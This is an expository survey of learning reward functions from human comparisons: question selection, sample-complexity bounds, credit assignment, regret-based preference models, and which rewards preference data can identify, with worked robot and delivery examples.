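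Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to train models to follow instructions. The datasets grew much larger. Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023. In 2025, the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a family of openly available reward models, were trained on 26 million pairs, with AI models doing most of the labelling under human guidance. Leading companies rarely publish such totals for their current models. A chatbot's reward model has much more to learn about what people want than a reward model for a single behaviour such as a backflip, because it has to judge answers to almost any request.

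### Choosing better questions

*APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for robotics, collects the main methods for choosing comparisons. One of them, *volume removal*, selects questions to which both answers are equally likely, since the answer should then rule out about half of the possible reward functions. But both answers are also equally likely when the two clips are identical and the person has to guess, so the method often shows people clips they can barely tell apart.

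A later method looks for the question with the highest *mutual information*, which measures how much an answer is expected to reveal about the reward function:

I = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reward function)

Here H is uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1. For two identical clips, both terms are 1, so the answer gives no information. Suppose instead that half of the plausible reward functions favour the first clip and half favour the second, and that the person picks the clip she prefers 95% of the time. The first term is still 1, but the second falls to 0.29, so the answer gives about 0.71 bits of information. Bıyık and colleagues report that this method also produces questions that are easier to answer.

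They also let an expert start with demonstrations, if she can give any, and then refine the result with comparisons. They argue that comparisons and rankings take less mental effort than numerical ratings, but provide no measurements of their own.

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) looks for questions that are easy to answer by picking pairs of clips in which a robot arm moves a lot and in clearly different directions. It also gives the robot a bonus for visiting rarely visited states that people seem to like. On six simulated tasks, such as opening a door or closing a window, its best version had an average success rate of 97%, compared with 53% to 70% for five earlier methods.

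In these simulations, each task's built-in reward function supplied the verdicts, so the gain can't have come from clips that were easier for a person to compare. It must have come from more informative clips, better exploration or both. Ni and colleagues also report improvements on four tasks with a real robot.

### Are comparisons harder to learn from than rewards?

A comparison contains less information than a pair of rewards, because the rewards determine the comparison, but it can still be better for learning. When Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model on the true total reward of each clip, it did much worse on the robotics tasks than a model trained on comparisons. This is probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict. On the games, neither kind of training was consistently better.

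Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that learning from comparisons need not be much harder, provided that the expert's choices follow a known formula such as the Bradley–Terry model. They connect the expert to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm through a program that works as follows:

1. The program keeps the set of all reward functions that fit the expert's answers so far, along with one fixed reference run.
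2. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new run, the program checks how much better or worse than the reference run it is according to each of these functions.
3. If they nearly agree, the program returns that value without asking the expert.
4. If they disagree, the expert compares the new run with the reference run many times. The program converts the share of wins into a value and removes the reward functions that do not fit it.

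With this program, the algorithm needs no more practice than it would with true rewards. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of questions is at most

d² / (α²·g²)

where d measures the complexity of the possible reward functions, g is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the formula that turns differences in value into probabilities. The amount of practice does not appear in this expression. An algorithm that practises for a million runs may need no more answers than one that practises for a thousand.

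The slope matters because the size of a gap is hard to estimate when the expert almost always picks the same run. Measuring a gap of 1 with a typical error of 0.1 takes about 500 comparisons of the same two runs. Measuring a gap of 5 with the same error takes about 15,000, because she picks the better run 99.3% of the time. The proof treats every answer as an independent random draw, but a person asked the same question 500 times will mostly repeat her first answer.

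Wang and colleagues also proved that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the expert never makes mistakes. Suppose she always ranks run A above run B and run B above run C. One policy always produces B, and another produces A or C with equal probability. The better policy depends on whether B is worth more than the average of A and C, and a perfect ranking does not reveal this. If she makes mistakes according to a known formula, how often she makes them shows how far apart the runs are in value.

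Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how quickly a learner can improve when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. They prove that after T rounds of comparisons, the return of the learned policy falls short of the best possible return by at most about

√(κ·d³ / T)

again leaving out constants and logarithms. The number κ is the inverse of the smallest slope. According to this bound, halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds, and doubling the number of features takes eight times as many for the same accuracy.

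They also bound the *regret*, which is the total shortfall of all the policies the learner tries. It grows at most in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. But Sekhari and colleagues had shown in 2023 that, in the worst case, a learner can achieve this only if the number of questions grows in proportion to T.

Many problems are easier than the worst case. In a second version of the algorithm, the program collects a large batch of paired runs before it asks anything, then picks the most informative pairs, which several people can compare at the same time. The program keeps a matrix V that records how much evidence it has about each feature. Comparing two runs whose features differ by x adds x·xᵀ to V, and the program picks the pair that increases the determinant of V the most. Suppose there are two features and V has 2 and 1 on its diagonal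 and zeros elsewhere. Comparing runs that differ by 1 in only the first feature would raise the determinant from 2 to 3, while comparing runs that differ by 1 in only the second would raise it to 4, so the program asks about the second feature.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithms on a simulated cart and pole, computing the verdicts from the task's own reward. With at most 150 comparisons, the learner did about as well as an ordinary reinforcement learning program that looked up the true reward 4.9 million times. The version that chose its questions needed the fewest comparisons.

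But looking up a reward takes a program almost no computation, and the comparison learner retrained its policy in each of 30 rounds. If each training step used as many simulated moves as in the ordinary program, the comparison learner practised for about 88 million moves, 18 times as many as the ordinary program.

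## What if the expert cannot say which step was good?

When a weak expert compares two whole runs, the learner finds out which run was better but not which steps made it better. The expert could answer more detailed questions only if she knew more about the task.

### From a single move to a whole policy

| What she compares | What she must know |
|---|---|
| Two actions in the same state | How things will turn out after each action |
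| Two states | How well the agent can do from each state |
| Two short clips | Whether the part she sees is good, although its consequences may come later |
| Two whole runs | Which result is better |
| Two policies | Which results are better over many runs, since one run may be lucky |

Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that chess commentators give two of these kinds of verdict. Commentators mark moves with symbols from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and use other symbols to show which side is better in a position. A mark on a move is a prediction of how the game should go from there, while a mark on a position sums up everything the players have done so far.

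The quality of a move can differ from the quality of the position it leads to. An excellent move may be the only one that avoids immediate defeat, yet still leave the player in a poor position. A bad move may miss a checkmate but leave the player comfortably ahead. In the annotated game that Fürnkranz and colleagues reproduce, Black's thirteenth move gets a "?", while one alternative gets the milder "?!" and another gets "??" because it leads to a lost position. To give these marks, the commentator had to work out what would follow each move. A spectator who knows only the rules can't do that, but she can see who won.

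An expert's judgements of individual actions are especially useful when she takes all the consequences into account, because the agent can then simply choose the action she prefers in each state. But Wirth and colleagues explain that if she judges only the immediate effect, her judgements are hard to combine, because they don't show whether a small gain in one state is worth a loss in another.

An expert needs little knowledge to compare policies, but the learner needs many comparisons. If one policy's runs beat another's 60% of the time, the expert has to compare about 100 pairs of runs before the learner can be fairly sure which policy is better. If the learner relies only on such win rates, it also needs new comparisons for every new pair of policies.

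### Letting the current policy finish the run

Fürnkranz and colleagues found a way to get verdicts on actions from someone who judges only whole runs. The program works out the consequences by trying them:

1. It picks a set of sample states and starts with a random policy.
2. In each state, it takes one of the possible actions and lets the current policy finish the run. It does this several times for every action.
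3. It compares the runs that began with different actions. If the runs that began with action a win significantly more often than those that began with action b, it records that a is better than b in this state.
4. For each pair of actions, it trains a classifier on these records to predict the better action in any state. The new policy takes the action that wins the most votes from the classifiers, and the program returns to step 2.

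An earlier version by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, defines the preference in step 3 as

a is better than b in state s under policy π if P(run after a beats run after b) > P(run after b beats run after a)

Suppose the robot in the row of ten states always goes left, and the expert prefers runs that get further right. From state 5, a run that begins with a step right reaches state 6 before the robot follows its policy back left, while a run that begins with a step left never gets beyond state 5. The expert prefers the first run, and the same happens in every other state, so after one round the robot goes right everywhere.

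The method can also learn from incomplete information. An older version of the algorithm learned from a state only if one action was clearly better than all the others. When Fürnkranz and colleagues increased the number of actions in a pole-balancing task from three to nine, the share of states that the older version could use fell from 59% to 27%. Their version needs only one clear difference between any two actions, and it could use 74% of the states with three actions and 78% with nine. In this test, the program compared actions by their numerical returns instead of using a human judge, so the gain came from using more of the comparisons.

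Akrour and colleagues learn to rank whole policies. The ranking doesn't show which action was responsible for a good run, so the robot has to search for a better policy by trial and error. Fürnkranz and colleagues obtain a separate training example for each state, but they need a simulator that can start from any state and try every action there. A swarm of real robots can't do this because it can't return to an earlier moment.

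The expert would also have to make far more comparisons than a person has the patience for. In the chemotherapy experiment, a single state took 60 comparisons, because the four doses formed six pairs and each pair needed ten paired runs.

The verdicts also depend on the current policy. A sacrifice in chess may win only if the player finds the right moves afterwards, so it will look like a mistake if the program plays the rest of the game badly. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that such trial runs are considerably less reliable in chess than in Go.

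### Feedback on every action

The expert can also judge actions directly while the agent is working. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a person watch the agent and give its actions numerical rewards. The agent learned to predict this feedback and took whichever action it expected the person to rate highest. By its third game of Tetris, it cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times as fast as the best programs of the time that learned without a teacher.

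Knox and Stone later wrote, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, that anyone who knows the task should ideally be able to use such methods, whatever their programming skill. But the trainer still has to judge single actions. Because the agent picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, the trainer's rating has to account for the action's later effects. This is easy in Tetris, where a badly placed piece leaves a visible hole. It is harder with a swarm, where the trainer would have to say whether one robot was right to turn left at a wall.

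Wilson et al. and Christiano et al. used short clips, a compromise between single actions and whole runs. The expert sees a stretch of behaviour but must judge it without seeing how the run ends.

### One verdict for twenty steps

When the expert judges whole runs, the learner faces the *credit assignment problem* of working out which steps deserve credit for a good result.

Suppose a robot carries a cup of water across a room twice, in 20 steps each time. The two runs, A and B, differ only in three steps. In step 4, the robot holds the cup upright in A and tilts it slightly in B. In step 11, it passes beside a laptop in A and over the laptop in B. In step 18, it brushes against a vase in A but not in B.

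The expert prefers A because of the laptop. Most methods give each step a score and compare the totals. The 17 identical steps cancel out, so only the differences in the other three matter:

| Explanation of her verdict | Step 4 | Step 11 | Step 18 | A's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the upright cup matters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All three differences matter equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
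| What she had in mind | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, all three explanations give a 73% probability that she prefers A, so her verdict doesn't favour any of them. A ranking support vector machine with a separate weight for each difference would pick the even split, because it keeps the weights small, and the robot would then learn to brush against vases.

Each of the three differences may have been for the better or for the worse, which makes eight combinations. Even if the expert never makes mistakes, her verdict rules out only the combination in which all three were for the worse. If two runs differ in all 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and one verdict still rules out only one of them.

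More comparisons can show which steps were good if they separate the differences between runs. For example, if the expert prefers a run that is just like A but does not touch the vase, the even split no longer fits the comparisons.

### Two recent remedies

In practice, the learned step scores can be almost useless. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined the rewards a standard method had learned for a simulated robot arm closing a box. The learned rewards were nearly flat within each clip, although the true reward rose and fell. They attribute this to the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on each clip's total reward and can fall little further once the better clip's total is ahead.

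Their remedy adds a single demonstration of the task. For every step in a clip, the program searches the demonstration for the most similar state and action and measures the distance d between them. The weight of step t is

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / (sum of exp(−d/τ) over all steps in the clip)

where a small τ concentrates the weight on the most similar steps. The program then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the weighted totals.

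On eight simulated tasks with 200 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' method had an average success rate of 69%, compared with 42% for the standard method and 56% for the best of the four other methods that used only comparisons. However, their method also used a demonstration, which those methods did not. Gao and colleagues report that it also beat most methods that combine demonstrations with comparisons. But a weak expert cannot give even one demonstration, so someone else would have to provide it. The method also gives more weight to steps that resemble good behaviour. A decisive mistake, such as carrying water over a laptop, may resemble nothing in the demonstration and would then receive very little weight.

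*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) fits step scores whose totals explain the expert's verdicts, but uses only the totals to train the policy. It gives each clip a weight proportional to exp(total/λ), where λ controls how strongly it favours the best clips, and trains the policy to imitate all the actions in a clip according to that weight.

They compared this with a version that weights each action by its own score. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 comparisons, the average success rate was 78% with whole-clip weights and 67% with single-step weights. With 50 comparisons, the rates were 51% and 40%. When the program learned its scores from 64-step clips but trained the policy on shorter pieces, the success rate fell from 78% with 64-step pieces to 70% with 16 steps and 64% with 8.

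Most of these verdicts came from a program, but ten people also judged 50 pairs each on two of the tasks. For opening a door, the better version of *PAWS* succeeded 86% of the time, and the best competing method 77%. For pressing a button, the rates were 57% and 55%, too close to show which method is better.

*PAWS* doesn't identify which step was good, so it would copy everything in run A, including the contact with the vase. This works well when the steps within a clip are of similar quality, as in these experiments, where each clip came from one of four policies of different skill. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for single steps to work better when good and bad actions alternate.

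### Do outcomes contain enough information?

A learner that sees only results might seem to need vastly more data than one that sees a reward for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions it does not. They first consider a program that receives only the total reward of each run. It looks for the step rewards whose totals fit best, then uses them to predict the return of a new policy. Leaving out constants, its error is at most about

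H^(3/2) · √(C·log(N/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of runs, N is the number of reward functions the program considers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. According to this bound, runs that are twice as long require eight times as many runs for the same accuracy. That is a real cost, but it grows far more slowly than the number of possible explanations.

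C measures how well the data covers the new policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes that action in that state to how often the data-collecting policy did. Suppose a robot chooses between two moves at each of 20 steps, and the next state is the same either way. If the data comes from random choices, each move appears half the time at every step, so C is at most 2. Any particular sequence of 20 moves appears only about once in a million runs, but the bound does not require the data to contain the whole sequence.

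Wrong step rewards can still add up to the right total, for instance if the program sets the reward for an early step too high and the reward for a later step too low. But if many runs pass through the same state, they combine different beginnings with different endings. Those endings cannot all cancel an error in one beginning, so some totals will be wrong and the error can be detected.

This argument requires *Markov* states, where the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. The data must cover the states and actions that matter, and the true reward must be among those the program considers.

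Jia and colleagues extend the result to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The error bound then gains a factor of V·e^(2V), where V is the highest possible return. This factor is about 7 if V is 1 and about 110,000 if V is 5. They say an exponential factor of this kind is unavoidable with the Bradley–Terry model.

The result is much weaker for language models that write one word at a time. Their state is the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. C can then be as large as the ratio for whole texts, which may grow exponentially with the length of the text.

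If the program can also restart from any point, as in the method of Fürnkranz and colleagues, it can build step rewards from results alone. Jia and colleagues prove that the *advantage* of an action, measured against any chosen policy, is a suitable reward. The advantage is the expected return from taking the action and then following the policy, minus the expected return from following the policy straight away. On average, the advantages over a whole run add up to the run's return minus a constant, so the best policy stays the same.

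Using the expected return as a reward can fail because it counts the same future success again at every step. In the row of states, let the reward be 1 for entering state 10, the discount factor 0.9 and the chosen policy "always go right". With expected returns as rewards, a robot in state 9 earns 1 by finishing, but about 8.5 by moving back and forth between states 8 and 9 forever. With advantages as rewards, it earns 0 by finishing and −1 by moving back and forth forever.

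### Checking the steps of a calculation

In mathematical reasoning, *outcome supervision* judges only the final answer, and *process supervision* judges every step. In the best-known comparison of the two, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems. Some models learned from whether the final answer was correct, and others from people's verdicts on each step. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), step verdicts improved performance by about 8%. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) still cites the finding in support of a program that checks the intermediate arithmetic in answers to financial questions.

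This does not contradict the theorem. A person who checks each step of a ten-step solution gives ten verdicts instead of one, and the extra verdicts should help. The theorem also ignores moderate differences in the amount of data, and its main condition fails for text. Jia and colleagues think any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes.

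Work from 2024 supports them to some extent, because it used final answers to judge individual steps. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on final answers to estimate, from a partial solution, the chance that the solution will end correctly. It marks a step as an error if the estimate drops sharply after that step. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) finishes a partial solution many times and scores its latest step by the percentage of attempts that end correctly, much as Fürnkranz and colleagues had judged an action by the runs that followed it. Since then, reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero have learned mostly from checks of the final answer.

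Mathematics is also unusual in that a person can check a step without foreseeing where it leads. She may be able to confirm that a line of algebra follows from the one above even if she could never solve the problem. Judging whether the step brings the solution any closer is harder and takes the same foresight as judging a chess move.

### What does a person judge in a short clip?

A clip shows part of a run, so the expert can judge it either by how much reward the agent collected during the clip (its *partial return*) or by how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones (its *regret*). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that nearly all earlier work assumed that people judge by partial return.

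They give the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before a bad crash. In the other, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car has not yet hit anything, but most people would probably prefer the second.

In an environment without chance, the regret of a clip is

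regret = V(first state) − (reward during the clip + V(last state))

where V(s) is the highest return the agent can get from state s. The probability that the expert prefers clip 1 is then σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1), with the same logistic function σ as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for each step along the row of states until it reaches state 10, with no discount. In one clip, the robot goes from state 3 to state 5. In another, it goes from state 7 to state 5. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that the expert is equally likely to prefer either one. The first clip has a regret of 0, because both steps moved the robot toward state 10. The second has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4, because the robot wasted two steps and now needs two more to get back to state 7. The regret model predicts that the expert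 prefers the first clip 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues also tested the models on people by having online workers compare clips from a delivery game, in which a vehicle crosses a grid to its destination and has to avoid sheep. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better than the partial return model, and the rewards learned using it led to better policies.

However, the regret model assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people are less likely to do so when they know less about the task. A good route on a small grid is easy to see, but a weak expert watching a few seconds of a swarm does not know what the robots could have achieved from there, so she may have to judge by the visible results.

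Comparing whole runs avoids much of this difficulty. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two models make the same predictions if the environment involves no chance and both runs start in the same state and continue to the end.

### Mistaking regret for reward

If people judge clips by regret but the program assumes they use partial return, it will misinterpret their judgements. In the car example, it would infer that scraping a wall earns more reward than driving without touching one.

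*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the general case. The step scores that best explain regret-based verdicts are the advantages measured against the best policy, which are 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. In the row of states, going right scores 0, and going left scores −2 because the robot wastes one step and needs another to return.

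As long as the row stays the same, these scores make going right the best policy. But they describe what to do in this row, not what the expert values. Suppose a shortcut opens, so going left from state 1 now leads straight to state 10. From state 3, the shortcut takes three steps and the old route takes seven. A robot with the true reward would take the shortcut, since each step reduces its reward by 1, but a robot with the learned scores would still go right, because each step left counts as a mistake.

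Partial return causes a problem even when people do judge by it. Adding the same number to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted verdicts do not change. We therefore cannot tell from such comparisons whether each step earns −1 or +1, even though the robot should reach state 10 as soon as possible in the first case and never reach it in the second. Researchers often avoid this problem by making every run equally long, so that the added number cannot affect which policy is best. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model does not have this problem, and that with unlimited comparisons it always identifies a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

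### Comparing moments over a long run

All these methods score each step individually. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) instead compares pairs of moments, each consisting of a state and an action. M(x, y) measures how strongly the user prefers moment x to moment y, and M(y, x) is its negative. To compare two policies, the method averages M over all pairs of moments, weighting each pair by how often the policies produce those moments in the long run. A policy is optimal if no other policy beats it on average.

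A user's preferences can be circular, which the Bradley–Terry model rules out. For example, a user might prefer whichever moment is better on at least two of a robot's position, speed and stability. Moment A could then beat B on position and speed, B beat C on position and stability, and C beat A on speed and stability.

Colaço Carr and colleagues proved that, in finite environments where the robot's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though it may have to include random choices. They also showed how to find one efficiently. With 100 states and two actions, the calculation has 301 unknowns, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ policies that don't involve chance. For larger problems, they give a step-by-step algorithm whose shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds.

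They tested a neural-network version on 13 simulated control tasks, most of which lasted up to 2,048 steps, and concluded that it learns more efficiently than SPPO, an earlier method. The evidence for individual tasks is less clear, because in 12 of the 13 the new method's range of likely results was either higher than SPPO's or overlapped with it, and an overlap may mean no difference.

In the main experiments, M came from a formula. A weak expert could not supply M herself, because she would have to compare single moments. A program would first have to learn M from her verdicts on longer stretches of behaviour, which would bring back the credit assignment problem.

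## What do comparisons reveal about the goal?

However many demonstrations or comparisons an expert gives, the learner may still be unable to tell what she wants. Suppose a delivery robot can leave a parcel at the customer's door, with a neighbour or at the depot, and the customer prefers them in that order. If she demonstrates perfectly, she always brings the parcel to the door, so the robot learns that no other result is better, but not whether she prefers the neighbour to the depot. If she compares only the neighbour and the depot, the robot learns which of those she prefers, but not that she likes the door best. With a hand-designed reward, she gives each result a value, so the robot has nothing to infer, although the values may be wrong.

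### Rewards that fit the same data

A reward function is *partially identifiable* if other reward functions would fit the expert's data equally well, however much data she provided. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward function would leave each kind of data unchanged. They assume unlimited data and an expert who behaves as the learner expects.

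Perfect demonstrations leave the most doubt about the reward. Even if the demonstrator shows every best action in every state, any reward that makes exactly those actions best is consistent with the demonstrations. In the delivery example, the values of the neighbour and the depot could be swapped without changing the best actions.

Demonstrations with random mistakes leave less doubt about the reward, because how often the expert picks a worse action shows how much worse it is. But they still don't reveal potential-based shaping, because it changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for economic models of choice. The demonstrations also don't reveal a change that moves reward between an action's chance outcomes without changing the action's average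 reward.

Comparisons can leave almost no doubt about the goal if the expert's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose she compares a clip of a single step with an empty clip in which nothing happens. If she prefers the step 73% of the time, its reward is 1. Such comparisons would reveal the reward for every possible step, but they would make little sense to a real person. If the clips were of equal length, as before, comparing them would not reveal a constant added to every step's reward.

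| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Demonstrations with random mistakes | Potential-based shaping; moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action | Yes |
| Comparisons of whole runs, with Bradley–Terry mistakes | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state | Yes |
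| Comparisons of clips of any length, with Bradley–Terry mistakes | None, except for steps that can never happen | Yes |
| Comparisons of clips, without mistakes | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number; in some environments, any change that keeps their order and signs | Not always |

The remaining uncertainty about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. For example, if the expert sees everything that matters and makes mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons of whole runs determine each run's return up to an additive constant that is the same for every run. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) points out that this constant does not affect which policy is best.

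Perfect demonstrations already show the best policy, but they can leave the reward uncertain. That uncertainty can do harm when the environment changes, which is when a reward is more useful than a recorded demonstration. Suppose a robot crosses a wet corridor and falls on one step in ten. One reward function gives 1 for a successful step and −9 for a fall, so a step is worth 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 on average. Another gives 0 for both. A demonstrator would act the same way under either, because only the average affects her choice of action. If the floor gets wetter and the robot falls on half its steps, a step is worth −4 on average under the first reward and still 0 under the second.

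An expert could show that she dislikes falls by comparing a clip of a fall with a clip of a successful step. But if the robot never fell during training, neither comparisons nor demonstrations would reveal this. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations may give any average value to an action whose effects differ in a new environment. This result depends on letting the reward for an action vary with its outcome.

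### 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 10

Suppose the depot is worth 1 to the customer, the neighbour 2 and the door either 3 or 10. If she never makes mistakes, she gives the same answers either way, so the learner cannot work out which value is correct, however many comparisons it sees.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, her mistakes reveal the difference:

| Comparison | Correct verdicts if the door is worth 3 | Correct verdicts if the door is worth 10 |
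|---|---|---|
| Neighbour and depot | 73% | 73% |
| Door and neighbour | 73% | 99.97% |
| Door and depot | 88% | 99.99% |

Error-free comparisons of results reveal only the order of their values, which is *ordinal* information. The rate of mistakes also reveals how far apart the values are, which is *cardinal* information. Noisy comparisons of clips therefore leave less doubt about the reward than perfect ones, as Skalse and colleagues find.

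The distances between the values of outcomes matter when the robot has to choose under uncertainty. One route always gets the parcel to the neighbour, which is worth 2. A short cut gets it to the door with probability p, but otherwise the robot has to return to the depot, which is worth 1. If the door is worth 3, the short cut is worth 1 + 2p on average and beats the safe route when p is above 1/2. If the door is worth 10, the short cut is worth 1 + 9p on average and is better when p is above 1/9. So with a 30% chance of success, the robot should take the safe route in the first case and the short cut in the second.

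If chance plays no part and the expert ranks whole runs, her ranking is enough, because the robot can repeat the best run. But Knox and colleagues show that comparisons of short clips can fail even when chance plays no part and the expert makes no errors. Suppose a robot can finish in one step with a penalty of 10 or in two steps with smaller penalties. In one-step clips, the expert prefers either of the two smaller penalties to the large one, whether they are 4 each or 6 each. The robot therefore can't tell from her verdicts whether the two-step route has a total penalty of 8, which would make it the better route, or 12, which would make it the worse one.

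### Which formula do her mistakes follow?

To turn mistakes into distances, the learner has to know how the two are related. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider another version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability depends on the ratio of two positive values:

P(A preferred to B) = u_A / (u_A + u_B)

Suppose the customer prefers the neighbour to the depot in 67% of comparisons, the door to the neighbour in 83%, and the door to the depot in 91%. Both formulas fit these rates exactly, but they give different values:

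| Assumed formula | Depot | Neighbour | Door | Take the short cut if its chance of success is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of values | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 | above 30% |
| Ratio of values | 1 | 2 | 10 | above 11% |

If the chance of success is 20%, the robot should take the safe route under the first formula and the short cut under the second. More comparisons would not help, because both formulas give the same value for every rate. Wang and colleagues proved that the best policy can remain undetermined even when the learner has narrowed the possible formulas to two.

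The Bradley–Terry model may also misjudge how much better one answer is than another, because it infers this from how often people choose the worse one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of answers from a language model. In one pair, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the other, one answer contains dangerous medical advice. People would choose the better answer nearly every time in both pairs, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

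Assumptions about what the expert judges can replace assumptions about her mistakes. If she judges clips by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, she prefers the better decision even when it turns out badly. A customer for whom the short cut is worth the risk would then prefer a clip of the robot taking it and failing over a clip of a safe delivery. Her comparisons reveal the right choice even if she never makes a mistake, provided she can tell which decision was better.

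### Asking how much better

Training a language model involves a similar gamble, because the model can't learn a separate strategy for every prompt and training has to trade gains on some prompts against losses on others. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two models and three prompts. On one prompt, the first model avoids a critical medical error, which is worth 100. On each of the other two, the second model has better style, which is worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far more valuable.

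An algorithm that receives only comparisons provably cannot always choose the best model. Zhao and colleagues treat a language model as a fixed set of strategies and training as learning which strategy to use for which prompts. They show that for any training method that uses only comparisons, there are goals for which the best achievable model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much ordinary training loses.

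Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have this problem. *Backtracking*, where a model goes back to revise its earlier steps, makes an answer longer but can fix mistakes. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and chose two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. An AI judge preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Because both answers were always correct, the judge saw the added length but never a pair in which only the answer with backtracking was correct.

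One remedy is to ask people how much better an answer is. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Participants reported that this took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain comparisons. So the amounts contain consistent information that the Bradley–Terry model does not recover from the comparisons. However, the payments were hypothetical, and a person may not know what avoiding a medical error is worth.

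A few numerical judgements may be enough. According to a theorem that Zhao and colleagues take from voting theory, the loss stays within a constant factor if the number of such judgements grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also uses numerical information, and allows people's judgements to vary more for some answers than for others. Comparisons alone cannot determine an answer's value or the spread of judgements about it, because doubling every value and every spread would leave the verdicts unchanged. Both can be recovered from each answer's chances of exceeding two fixed levels of quality.

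The expert can also compare whole policies. The robot could ask the customer whether she prefers a policy that always delivers to the neighbour or one that reaches her door three times in ten and otherwise returns to the depot. If she chooses by average value, she picks the first when the door is worth 3 and the second when it is worth 10. By varying the odds, the robot can find where her preference switches, and so learn the value of the door without relying on her mistakes. Skalse and colleagues prove that perfect comparisons of this kind are enough to find the best policy. But she has to understand the odds or watch many runs of each policy.

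### Pairs that nobody compares

Comparisons reveal only the aspects of the goal on which the compared behaviours differ, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains. If a robot carrying water never touches the vase in the runs the expert compares, her verdicts contain no information about the vase.

The comparisons also have to connect the behaviours to one another. *ResponseRank* (2025) discusses datasets that compare items only within one domain, such as poems with other poems. If such a dataset also compares recipes only with recipes, adding 5 to the value of every poem would leave every predicted verdict unchanged. This matters only if the learner has to choose between a poem and a recipe.

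Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure called *connectivity*, which is high when the compared pairs tightly constrain the differences in value that matter in later use. They also consider the *margin*, the difference in value between two answers, because a small error in the estimated values is less likely to reverse a large difference.

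Researchers trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They tested all four on answers from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, treating another reward model's verdicts as correct.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
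| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

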